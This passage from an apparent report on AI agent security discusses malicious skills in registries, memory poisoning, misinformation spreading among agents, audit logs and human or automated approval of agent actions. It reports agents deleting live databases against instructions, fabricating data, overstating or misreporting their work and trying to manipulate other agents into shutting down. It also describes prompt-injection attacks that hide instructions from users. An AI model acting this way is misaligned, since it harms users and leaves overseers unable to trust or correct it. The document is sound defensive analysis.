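The rate on ClawHub was unusually high. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two registries that index public code on GitHub. Automated analysis of the files flagged 4,287 skills as suspicious, and the researchers ran each one in an isolated environment, with fake passwords and keys as bait, and recorded what it did. Of the 762 that set off an alarm, two reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. One publisher was responsible for 85 of them. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

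The true number is probably higher, because each test run lasted at most 60 seconds. The researchers re-examined a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed, which suggests about 80 more in total. Most of the others in that sample contained triggers that did not activate during the test.

The 157 skills contained 632 vulnerabilities, 84.2% of them in SKILL.md files and 8.5% in executable code. Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that scanning code misses the main attack surface. One email skill, for example, instructed the agent to blind-copy the attacker on messages with several recipients, without asking or telling the user.

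But a SKILL.md file can also contain ordinary commands, such as one that downloads and runs a program. The researchers classed only a third of the vulnerabilities as attacks through instructions. *MalSkillBench* (2026), which gathered 703 confirmed malicious skills from 50 ClawHub accounts, also found that most attacks used code and that prompt injection was rare. Reviewers therefore need to read the text, but much of what they should look for is familiar.

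Some published figures are far more alarming. *Agent Skills in the Wild* reports that 26.1% of 31,132 skills had at least one vulnerability, but that figure includes careless programming as well as malice. Holzbauer and colleagues found that scanners on two marketplaces flagged from 3.8% to 41.9% of skills. Five scanners all checked the same 27,111 skills, and all five flagged only 33 of them. The researchers compared 2,887 flagged cases with the projects the skills came from, and only 15 still looked suspicious. An attacker could build a convincing project around a malicious skill, so some of the others may still be harmful.

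When malicious skills are rare, most of a scanner's alerts can be false alarms. Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills, 160 of them malicious, and a scanner flags 14,000 of the 100,000. Even if the scanner catches every malicious skill, only about 1.1% of its alerts are correct. Scanners also miss attacks. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a search of about 150,000 skills that found 262 previously undisclosed malicious ones in three registries that already had security checks.

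### What existing supply-chain rules would have stopped

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a program's components, with their versions and suppliers. If someone discovers a flaw in a component, a company can search its SBOMs to see which programs contain that component. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published with international partners in July 2026, updates what an SBOM should contain. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the document replaces a 2021 version and covers all software, including AI software.

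The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published additional software bill of materials (SBOM) elements for AI systems in May. They cover models, datasets, software components, providers and licences, and are not mandatory, according to CSO Online's *CISA's AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026).

Companies can also require signed releases, which prove who published a file and that nobody has altered it since. They can also limit staff to approved software. The table shows how these measures apply to three of the attacks, assuming that a company treats skills as software.

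| Measure | ClawHavoc's fake prerequisite | Email skill's blind copies | Financial skill's changing links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill of materials | No, but helps find affected computers | No, but helps find affected computers | No, but helps find affected computers |
| Signed releases for skills | No, attackers can sign their own work | No, for the same reason | No, the product list is outside the signed files |
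| Approved list of programs | Yes, it blocks the malware | No, no new program runs | No, no new program runs |
| Approved list of skills and versions | Yes, if a reviewer reads the instructions | Yes, if a reviewer reads the instructions | Yes, if a reviewer notices the outside source |

A company that let only approved programs run would have stopped ClawHavoc without any rule specific to agents. That incident is therefore mostly a reason to apply existing rules, although many OpenClaw users are individuals without such controls. Guarding against the email skill takes more than existing rules, because a reviewer who checked only its code would have approved it.

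Signatures help more when an attacker takes over an existing skill. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills that pointed to seven abandoned GitHub projects. An attacker could have re-registered an old account name and published something else at the same address. A harness that accepted only updates signed by the original publisher would have rejected the replacement.

Several researchers want bills of materials to include information specific to agents. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes recording what an agent is allowed to do, which existing lists leave out. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes listing each skill's version, hash, declared permissions and dependencies. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) adds the names and descriptions that tool servers present to the model. Because an agent may use only some of its installed skills, *Harnessing Agent Skills*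 (2026) proposes keeping a separate record for each run, showing which skills were available and which the agent activated.

These records would make an investigation easier, but they would not reveal the problem with the email skill. Permission to send email is normal for an email skill. The hash identifies the skill's text but doesn't show what the text means, so a person or another program still has to read the instructions.

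### Proposed additions

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a trusted registry of outside components and an approved list of tools and versions that operators regularly verify. The version matters because an update can make a harmless skill malicious. Holzbauer and colleagues want marketplaces to store fixed copies of skills instead of linking to projects that their owners can change.

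Reviewers should compare what a skill does with its description. In the study by Liu, Chen and colleagues, 115 of the 157 malicious skills had capabilities that nobody could have inferred from their public descriptions. Instructions to hide something from the user are another warning sign, and a registry could ban them outright.

Wang tested a version of the agencies' advice against persuasive tool descriptions by removing the sales text and listing each tool's capabilities and limits in separate fields. On tasks with a numeric limit, the smaller model then chose correctly 88% of the time, up from 49%. Warning models that some tools were commercial partners helped only one of the five tested, so Wang argues that the registry should fix the problem and also randomise the order of its listings.

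Limits on loading components at run time are harder to design. The harness could refuse any skill or package not on the approved list, but the financial skill was already installed when it fetched its links. A ban on all outside content would also stop a parcel-tracking skill from looking up a delivery. A more workable rule might let each skill contact only the addresses its reviewer has approved, and require a new review before it contacts others. An approved address can still return hostile text, so the defences against prompt injection remain necessary.

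These additions mostly extend familiar controls to text and to changes at run time. The NSA seems to see a larger gap. It co-wrote the agencies' advice to keep AI security within existing frameworks, but its *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), also from May, warns of "novel and systemic risks" that established defences do not adequately address. Many of the weaknesses it describes are less novel. TechInformed's summary lists weak access controls, misconfiguration and limited audit logs among them.

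### Who can check components

Anthropic's documentation advises users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit untrusted ones thoroughly, but few people can do such an audit. Liu, Chen and colleagues found an altered copy of a legitimate presentation skill. The attacker had added three lines to a file of more than 480, instructing the agent to run a "backup script" that uploaded the user's files to an outside server. A small firm would probably miss this change, and it would have to check again after every update.

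Registries can check skills once for everyone. Comparing a flagged skill with its project cost Holzbauer and colleagues less than one cent. At that price, checking all 238,180 skills in their collection would cost about $2,300. Human review of the remaining doubtful cases would cost more, but a registry could start with new and popular skills.

A law requiring registries to review components would have to define "registry" carefully, because ClawHub stores the skills it offers, while Skills.sh links to projects on GitHub and adds entries automatically when people install skills with its command-line tool. Strict requirements might also push publishers to sites the law can't reach. Agent developers could reduce that risk by having their products install components only from registries that meet the standard, unless an administrator changes the setting. Large operators could keep shorter lists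 of their own, and the company with the inbox agent would mainly have to keep the default setting.

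## False information that agents absorb and pass on

The inbox agent can go wrong by relying on false information even if every component is sound. Suppose a fraudster posing as a regular supplier writes to say it has changed banks, and the agent saves the new account number in its notes. Nobody has stolen any data, and every system is running normally. Weeks later, the agent that pays invoices reads the note and sends the company's money to the fraudster.

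Epistemic risk is the risk that agents, or the people who rely on them, come to hold and act on false beliefs. An agent believes something only in the sense that it treats it as true when choosing an action. A data leak or an outage is harmful in itself, but a false belief does damage only when an agent or a person acts on it. The company may therefore have time to correct the mistake, but a false note looks just like a true one, so nothing prompts anyone to check it.

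False beliefs can spread within one agent's stored memory, among agents that trust each other's output, and through the public knowledge that people and agents both draw on.

### One agent's memory

Memory poisoning means planting false or hostile content in an agent's stored memory so that it affects later tasks. Attackers usually do this through prompt injection. The agent only has to save a note, such as one that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. The note has no effect until a later task involves exporting a file.

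*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) tested six models on 700 cases, made by combining documents such as news articles, legal filings and code with false memories. One model proposed a reusable attack template, a second explained why it had failed, and the first revised it. The researchers then measured separately whether an agent saved the false memory, retrieved it in a later conversation, and acted on it.

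When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories about things like the user's preferences, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2%. They saved 91.5% and 6.5%, respectively, of those designed to change what an agent does with its tools. Agents retrieved the false memory in at least 90% of later conversations on a related subject, but in no more than 18% of those on an unrelated one.

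Once an agent had retrieved a false memory during a related task with tools, it did what the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. That range excludes attacks that failed at an earlier step. Across all three steps, attacks on tool use succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tasks and at most 5% of unrelated ones.

GPT-5.5 saved far fewer false memories when Pulipaka and colleagues ran it in harnesses modelled on those of Claude and Gemini, which present documents and memory tools differently. Extra instructions not to form memories from outside documents also helped, but unevenly. The best-performing instructions cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 saved false preference memories to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the researchers adapted the attack to those instructions.

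*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracked the effects of hostile text after it entered an agent's memory. The researchers inserted the text into a tool's output during the first task, then let the agent, which ran on GPT-5.6-Luna, continue with ordinary office, travel, banking or messaging tasks. The text affected at least one later task in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on which of five memory systems the agent used. When the researchers optimised the text for each system, the range rose to 30% to 71%.

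An agent with a long history may be harder to mislead, because its memory holds many true notes alongside the false one. In longer runs that mixed all four kinds of work and began with about 50 ordinary conversations in memory, the range was 0% to 45%. This fits the criticism in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) that an earlier experiment, which reported storing over 95% of its false memories, was run in largely idealised conditions.

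False notes can also multiply, because an agent that follows one may save a record of what it did, and that record then looks like a precedent. In the memory system A-MEM, 63% of later sessions that retrieved the optimised text retrieved at least one such copy. Deleting only the original note would leave the copies in place.

### Groups of agents

Suppose the company replaces the inbox agent with five agents in a row. One reads the email, and the others find the order, apply the returns policy, calculate the refund and write the reply. Each is right 95% of the time when its input is correct, and none checks the one before it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is

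0.95^5 ≈ 0.77.

Almost a quarter of the cases therefore contain a mistake, although each agent looks reliable when tested alone.

The errors may not be independent, because agents that run on the same model and read the same documents tend to make the same mistakes. If all five failed on exactly the same emails, the whole chain would be right 95% of the time, so correlation actually makes a chain like this more reliable. But it makes cross-checking much less useful. Suppose three agents answer the same yes-or-no question and the company accepts the majority's answer. With independent errors, the majority is wrong with probability

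3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007,

or about 0.7% of the time. With fully shared errors it is wrong 5% of the time, and in each of those cases the three agents agree unanimously. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) warns for this reason that agreement between agents is an unreliable sign that they are right.

Discussion between agents does not reliably solve the problem either. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, had three agents debate questions of fact, common sense and morality after giving some of them a misleading passage. None of the agents was trying to deceive the others. When one of the three had read the passage, debate was never significantly better than a majority vote among three separate answers, one of them also from a misinformed model. On the moral questions it was worse, by 7 to 12 percentage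 points when the debaters voted. Debate helped only when at least two of the three had read the passage, and then only for some models. These figures come from the most misleading passages, so ordinary mistakes would probably do less damage.

A participant that lies persistently can do much more. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put one "fabricator" in a group with five honest agents. The fabricator promoted each of 540 invented claims, such as that a product belongs to a certain range. In each of ten rounds, the agents searched a simulated web, exchanged messages and updated their memories. The fabricator published a supporting article every round, and so did any honest agent that had accepted the claim.

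The ten models accepted between 0% and 9% of the false claims when asked about them outside the group. After ten rounds in the group, acceptance by the honest agents ranged from 34% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 96% for Qwen3-32B. Changing who could talk to whom had little effect on final acceptance for most models. In a separate test on two small models, removing the fabricator after five rounds changed acceptance by less than one percentage point, because the articles and memories it had left behind were enough to sustain the false belief.

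The simulated web was unusually favourable to the fabricator because its original pages never mentioned the invented things. Every article an agent found about them came from the fabricator or from someone it had convinced. A person who found three articles about an unfamiliar product and nothing against it might believe them too. The results therefore apply most to new or obscure subjects and less to claims that good sources already contradict.

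*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a live system in which several agents had email accounts, persistent memory and a shared chat server, and twenty invited researchers tried to break them over two weeks. One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the text and later added "holidays" with special rules. On one of these holidays, Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. It also shared the link with another agent unprompted.

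In a later test, a researcher impersonated Ash's owner, falsely accused a named person of planning violence and told Ash to warn everyone. Ash emailed its whole contact list, and within minutes several people wrote to ask about the message. Such cases show that agents can spread false information, but not how often they do. Communication between agents can also help. In another case, one agent recognised that a researcher was manipulating a second agent and warned it, and the two agreed on a safer policy.

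### Public knowledge

Anyone who can publish a web page can try to influence what AI systems tell their users. In March 2026, Chinese media exposed firms that did this for money, using a smart wristband that did not exist. Yu and colleagues report that promotional articles about the wristband led several AI assistants to recommend it as a top choice.

The business continued after the exposure, which made more people aware that they could buy such a service, according to Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (June 2026). Some earlier campaigns used invented reviews and fake hospital doctors. Sellers now describe the work in milder terms, such as "source management". They choose questions that customers are likely to ask, publish material that answers them, and then put the questions to the AI systems again. They consider the job done if the client's brand now appears in the answers.

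Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology told the newspaper that this is more like giving a model a doctored reference library than brainwashing it. The model is more likely to present a claim as a consensus if the claim appears many times, in a tidy format and apparently from many sources.

Planting false information doesn't always work. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited the concept within a week, but planted material on other topics mostly had no effect. The tools may have cited the invented concept because nothing else on the web competed with it, as in the simulated web with the fabricator.

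The most systematic proposal for protecting public knowledge is *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (March 2026), by Marchal, Chan and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind or Google Research. It defines an epistemic AI agent as one that pursues goals, such as acquiring knowledge, without sustained human input and actively shapes the information around it. The paper leaves aside whether such an agent has real beliefs, because safety depends on how the agent affects others. In one example, an agent reads a fictional story about a company's collapse and reports it as news. Other agents repeat the report, which then seems to have several sources.

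They want such agents to have three properties:

- **Competence that others can verify.** The agent should distinguish established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, keep its knowledge current, and assess how reliable other agents are.
- **Falsifiability.** It should disclose its evidence and method, and state what would make its conclusion wrong, so that people can challenge it.
- **Epistemic virtue.** It should avoid false statements, admit the limits of its knowledge and revise its conclusions when the evidence changes.

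Even a well-designed agent depends on its surroundings, so Marchal and colleagues also propose infrastructure. Agents would carry verifiable credentials, and content would carry a signed record of who made it and with what tools. When one agent queried another, both would log the exchange in a standard format, and a third agent could use the logs to settle disagreements. Libraries and universities would maintain "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections vetted by people, which others could check claims against. The public would help decide how much error is acceptable in fields such as medicine and law.

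The proposal argues for what should exist without testing a working system, and it has considerable drawbacks. Signed records show who made something but not whether it is true. They work only if most developers adopt them, they could help governments or companies monitor people, and they could make honest content without a record look suspicious. Today's models often give explanations that do not reflect how they reached an answer, so an agent might appear falsifiable when it is not. Some harms, such as people losing the habit of thinking critically, may take years to measure. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge all of these problems.

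### Whether false beliefs are a security problem

The three traditional goals of information security are confidentiality, integrity and availability. Security frameworks mostly use "integrity" to mean protection against unauthorised change, so information can be false and still have integrity. If an employee types a wrong price into the database, backups will preserve it, and a digital signature will confirm that nobody has altered it.

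Memory poisoning still fits fairly well under integrity. An outsider causes a change to the company's stored data, and the agent only carries it out, much as Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing file. But ordinary access control would not detect the change, because the agent has permission to write to its own memory. The existing rule needs one clarification, that a memory an agent forms from an outsider's text counts as the outsider's change, not the agent's.

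Errors that spread between a company's own agents are harder to classify. If nobody planted the error, it is a quality-control problem, like a spreadsheet mistake that other departments copy. Security staff may still be the right people to deal with it, because they already have the logs and can disconnect an agent. Jenkins and colleagues recommend that, before deploying agents, an organisation analyse how one agent's failure, manipulation or misconfiguration could trigger failures in others that depend on it. Security teams already do similar analyses for networks.

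The case of the invented wristband falls largely outside security. The promoters may have published only on websites they were entitled to use, in which case they made no unauthorised change that a security rule could forbid. Consumer law in many countries already bans fake reviews and advertisements for products that don't exist. The operator can still limit the damage, for example by requiring a purchasing agent to confirm that a known retailer has a product in stock before ordering it.

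Companies also guard against false beliefs with older controls that were never part of cyber hygiene. When a supplier announces a new bank account, a careful accounts department phones the supplier to confirm, using a number it already has. The same rule would have stopped the fraud against the two agents if the company had applied it to them.

### Source labels, memory review and cross-checks

Researchers have proposed several ways to prevent or remove false beliefs in agents. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) groups them into tracking where information came from, verifying it across agents, and memory hygiene.

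**Source labels.** The harness can label each note in the agent's memory with the document it came from, who sent the document and when. It can then stop a note from an outside email changing a payment. The harness has to write the label itself, because a hostile email could cause the model to record a false source. It also has to label summaries. If the agent condenses ten notes into one, the new note should be labelled with the least trusted of the ten sources.

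Detailed labels can expose private information. A record of every source behind a medical agent's conclusions, for example, may contain a patient's intimate history. Jenkins and colleagues suggest keeping routine records for a shorter time than evidence that regulators need, and letting each reviewer see only the part relevant to their question.

An operator can give each memory an expiry date, after which the agent must confirm it again or stop using it. Hostile text does not always lose its influence with time alone. In the longer runs by Yang and colleagues, its influence faded over successive tasks in four of the five memory systems, but it continued to affect about 15% of tasks in Letta, which keeps some notes permanently in the model's context. However, expiry may also remove true and useful memories, such as a note that a deaf customer can't take phone calls.

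Staff can also review memories directly. If the inbox agent saves 40 notes a day and each takes half a minute to check, the reviewer spends 20 minutes a day on them and may soon start to skim. Reviewing only notes that contain payment details, outside addresses or standing instructions would be more practical. To remove a false note completely, the operator must also find its copies. The harness could make this possible by recording which older memories the agent had read when it saved each new one.

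**Independent cross-checks.** Asking a second agent adds little if it relies on the same source as the first. A phone call would be an independent check on the supplier's bank details, but asking five agents that have all read the same email would not. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) recommends that systems distinguish first-hand evidence from repetition and check whether sources are independent. In its experiments, honest agents sometimes kept passing on false evidence after the deceiver had left.

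Some checks are very cheap. Becker and colleagues found that a one-sentence warning that the context might be unreliable recovered up to 18 percentage points of accuracy when the agents voted. Yu and colleagues found a much smaller benefit against a persistent fabricator. They compared four measures, and the baseline matches their result for Qwen3-8B, a small model, so stronger models may respond differently:

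| Measure | Honest agents that accepted the false claim at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| Labelling the original web pages as official | 83.4% |
| Reminding agents to think independently and judge the evidence | 79.7% |
| Publishing articles that refute the claim | 57.1% |
| Sending a correction to every honest agent | 27.8% |

The official labels could do little to help because the pages that carried them did not mention the invented things. The result is therefore weak evidence about source labels on memories, but better evidence for direct correction. An operator with many agents should be able to send all of them a correction at once. The channel for sending corrections needs strong protection, because an attacker who controlled it could plant false information in every agent.

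### The danger of rules about truth

Any rule against false information requires someone to decide what is false. A regulator that could fine operators for their agents' false statements might end up protecting the official view of a disputed question. Operators would also have an incentive to make their agents avoid controversial subjects altogether. Official-source labels carry a similar danger, because whoever awards them influences which publications agents trust.

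Marchal and colleagues recognise this difficulty and compare it with the mixed reception of social media companies' efforts against misinformation. They also ask how much an agent should challenge a user who wants to read about a flat Earth. One of their suggestions is a market where users choose between independently tested, clearly labelled agents that take different approaches. That would preserve choice, but people might choose the agents that flatter them, and a company's customers have no say in which agent it uses.

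The objection is much weaker against rules about how agents handle information. A rule could require that every stored memory have a source and a date, and that the operator be able to find and delete it along with its copies. An assessor could check a sample of memories for this without deciding whether any of them is true. A requirement to confirm new bank details through a second channel wouldn't need an official view of what is true either. Such rules would not stop an agent from repeating a falsehood from a reputable source, but employees who follow good procedures make that mistake too.

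## Records, agents' own reports and human approval

An assessor who samples an agent's memories has to find out what the agent read and did. The easiest way is to ask it. At the end of the day, the inbox agent might report that it answered 212 messages and refunded Ms Jones £30. The company can check this against two other kinds of evidence, so it has three in all:

- **The agent's own account** is text that the model produces, with the same weaknesses as its other text.
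- **The harness log** is a record that ordinary software makes of each message and tool call as it happens.
- **An outcome check** examines the result in another system, such as the bank's record of whether £30 reached Ms Jones.

The log can mislead too. It may show that the payment system accepted the refund, although the bank rejected it an hour later. But busy people mostly read the agent's own account, which is the least reliable of the three.

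### An agent that misreported the damage

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and the agent deleted it during a freeze on all changes. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the database back to an earlier state. This was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data himself.

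The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, adds that the agent fabricated data to cover up the error. The entry also says the data loss was permanent, which conflicts with Fortune's account.

It is unclear whether the agent made up its answer about the rollback or lacked the relevant information. Either way, a user who believed it would have given up on recoverable data. The agent also wrote that it had panicked, but this explanation comes from the same source as the false claim and is no more reliable. Replit responded mostly by changing the software around the model. It added automatic separation of test databases from live ones, improved the rollback function and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

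### How often agents misreport their work

False or overconfident reports are common in ordinary work too. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of what the agents had done. In 162 of them (37%), at least one claim contradicted the record or went beyond what it supported.

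The researchers also classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then withdrawn or corrected. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, though it had often done real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the changes to the wrong place. A log would have recorded the passed tests and the successful upload, so someone had to check the destination to find the mistake. Another agent reported that a repaired service was running and healthy when the healthy service was still the old version.

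In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents accurately report how much of a review they completed. They asked agents running on twelve models to review sets of files, for example in a security audit of a billing service, and used the tool calls to establish which files each agent had opened. A file counted as opened if the agent saw a single distinctive line of it, yet agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 80% of those incomplete runs, the agent misled the user, either by claiming a complete review or by not mentioning the unopened files.

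Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. These rates probably don't apply to a short job like answering one email, because the researchers made the tasks demanding after finding that simpler ones did not reliably lead to false claims. They suggest that training may reward reports that look successful, so admitting a gap lowers the score, but they did not test this.

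Software can catch many false reports if it has access to the record. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the agent's earlier actions. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same underlying model found 60% when they gave it the same records and simply asked it to look for unfaithful claims in the report.

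### What an adequate record contains

For the £30 refund, an adequate record would contain:

- the instruction, meaning Ms Jones's email and the company's standing instructions at the time;
- the sources the agent read, such as the order, the courier's tracking page and any notes from its memory;
- each tool call with its exact inputs, here the order number and the amount;
- the identity the agent used and the person or company whose authority it was acting on;
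- the result, including the payment system's reply and the name of anyone who approved the refund.

A conventional payment log already contains the account, the amount and the result. For an AI agent, the main additions would be the information it relied on and the source of that information. These would let an investigator determine whether a mistaken refund came from a customer's lie, an outdated tracking page or a false entry in the agent's memory. The record should also include the versions of the model and harness, because an update to either can change what the agent does.

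The agent must not be able to edit this record. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend running agents in isolated areas where they cannot write to logs. If an agent asks to delete a log, the system should hold the request until a person has reviewed it. An agent might destroy evidence without a bad motive, for example by deleting large old logs when someone asks it to free up disk space.

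*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents unknowingly ran planted code. Thirteen of the agents' final reports mentioned the security problem. Three of these denied that the code had run, but independent logs showed that it had run 2, 6 and 19 times in those trials. In another trial, an agent removed the file the code had created. An inspection of the final files would have missed the event, but a separate log of file changes recorded it.

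The harness should therefore send each entry straight to a separate system that accepts additions but no changes. Jenkins and colleagues also suggest cryptographic integrity checks. For example, each entry can include a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so altering an old entry creates a mismatch with the next. This reveals tampering but does not restore what was lost. The payment system should also keep its own log, because the harness cannot monitor what some tools do.

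### Why agents' logs are hard to use

The agencies warn that agents' logs are large, repetitive and loosely structured, which makes it hard to pick out what matters. Part of the reason is the way a harness works. It may send the model the whole text so far at every step, with the latest result added. If each step adds *k* words, a log that stores every call in full contains, after *n* steps,

k × (1 + 2 + … + n) = k × n(n + 1)/2 words.

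If an agent adds 500 words at each step and each step's record repeats all the earlier text, the records of a 40-step task total 410,000 words, of which only 20,000 are distinct. The harness can avoid the repetition by storing each passage once and referring back to it. But nobody will read even 20,000 words for every task, so most of the checking has to be automatic. The agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs.

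Jenkins and colleagues point out that the log entry an investigator needs may belong to another company, such as the supplier of a tool, so the operator has to arrange access by contract beforehand. Detailed logs also raise the same privacy problem as detailed source labels. The operator could reduce it by keeping the text of customers' emails separate from the list of actions.

### Who decides what needs approval

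Human approval is supposed to prevent mistakes, unlike a log, which helps after one has happened. The agencies want the people who design or operate an agent, not the agent itself, to decide which actions require approval. An agent that misclassifies a harmful action as harmless has no reason to request approval for it.

In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, ran into a problem with its login details during a routine job. It had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, but it deleted the live database anyway. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports the chief executive's account that the hosting company's system carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation.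 OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records that the database and its backups were gone in nine seconds. The agent admitted afterwards what it had done, but that was too late to help. To prevent the deletion, the harness or the hosting system would have had to stop the command and wait for a person to approve it.

The agencies recommend sorting actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They would require approval for actions where a mistake is costly, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. Reversibility depends partly on preparation. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, notes that nobody can unsend an email once the wrong person has read it, whereas a company can restore a deleted server if it made a copy beforehand. The copy has to be out of the agent's reach. PocketOS had backups, but they were stored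 so close to the main database that the same command erased them. (The hosting company says it later restored the data.)

The company should ask how much damage each of the inbox agent's actions could do before somebody would notice and undo it. Reversibility alone is a poor guide. Every email the agent sends is irreversible, but a message giving the delivery date can do little harm. A changed bank account number in the accounts system is easy to correct until the next payment goes out.

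### Whether people catch dangerous requests

People tend to pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. Automation bias is the related tendency to accept what a machine proposes even when there is reason to doubt it. Jenkins and colleagues warn that a confident explanation from an agent can encourage this bias.

The most detailed data on approvals come from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Its users accept 97% of requests to run individual commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure does not prove carelessness, because if one request in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. But many users have stopped reviewing commands altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off.

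Anthropic also tested human reviewers by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

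The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people guarding their own company's data might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was making automated review the default. But the difference is very large. The testers would also have added little to the automated reviewer, since they caught only six of the 116 commands it missed.

Some people let the agent work without approving each action and interrupt it when needed. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. However, users most often interrupted to correct the agent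 or supply technical details, or because it was slow or doing too much. Interrupting also works only if the user has time to react, and nobody could have interrupted a deletion that took nine seconds.

### What a tired reviewer misses

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. The first two catch rates in this table are assumptions, and the others come from Anthropic's experiment:

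| Reviewer | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive person | 90% | 1 |
| Tired person | 50% | 5 |
| Average tester | 13.6% | 8.6 |
| Tester after 50 or more requests | About 5% | 9.5 |
| Automated reviewer | 89% | 1.1 |

At ten seconds each, reviewing all 10,000 requests would take a person almost 28 hours. Asking about everything would therefore probably make the first reviewer as inattentive as the second.

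The company can make human approval more effective by asking for it less often. Anthropic estimated in its autonomy study that 0.8% of agents' actions through its general-purpose interface were irreversible. At that rate, a person who reviewed only irreversible actions would see 80 requests for every 10,000 actions. The estimate relies on a model's classifications. About half of the actions were software engineering, so the share would be much higher for an agent that mostly sends emails.

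Another option is to have an automated reviewer check requests before a person does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of its reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If a reviewer with that error rate also caught 89% of harmful requests, then out of 10,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, it would block about 9 harmful ones and 40 harmless ones. A person checking those 49 would find that almost one in five was harmful, instead of one in a thousand, and would have much more reason to pay attention.

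### Automated review

Anthropic's reviewer is a separate model that sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to approve an action. It also removes the tools' output, where an outsider might have hidden instructions. A quick first check flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower second check decides whether to block it. After a block, the agent can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to stop and a person takes over.

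The coding company Cursor has a similar system, which blocks about 4% of the actions it checks. Users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of conversations.

Automated reviewers can misjudge what a user has agreed to. In a test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, the earlier version of Anthropic's reviewer missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

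### Which actions merit a prompt

The company could divide the inbox agent's work like this:

| Action | Control |
|---|---|
| Looking up an order or drafting a reply | A log entry |
| Sending an ordinary reply | Automated review |
| Refunding up to £50 | A one-hour delay and a daily limit on the total |
| Deleting a customer's record | A copy that the agent cannot delete, kept for 30 days |
| Sending the customer list to an outside address | A block that the agent cannot override |
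| Refunding more than £50 | Approval by a person |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | Approval by a person who has phoned the supplier |

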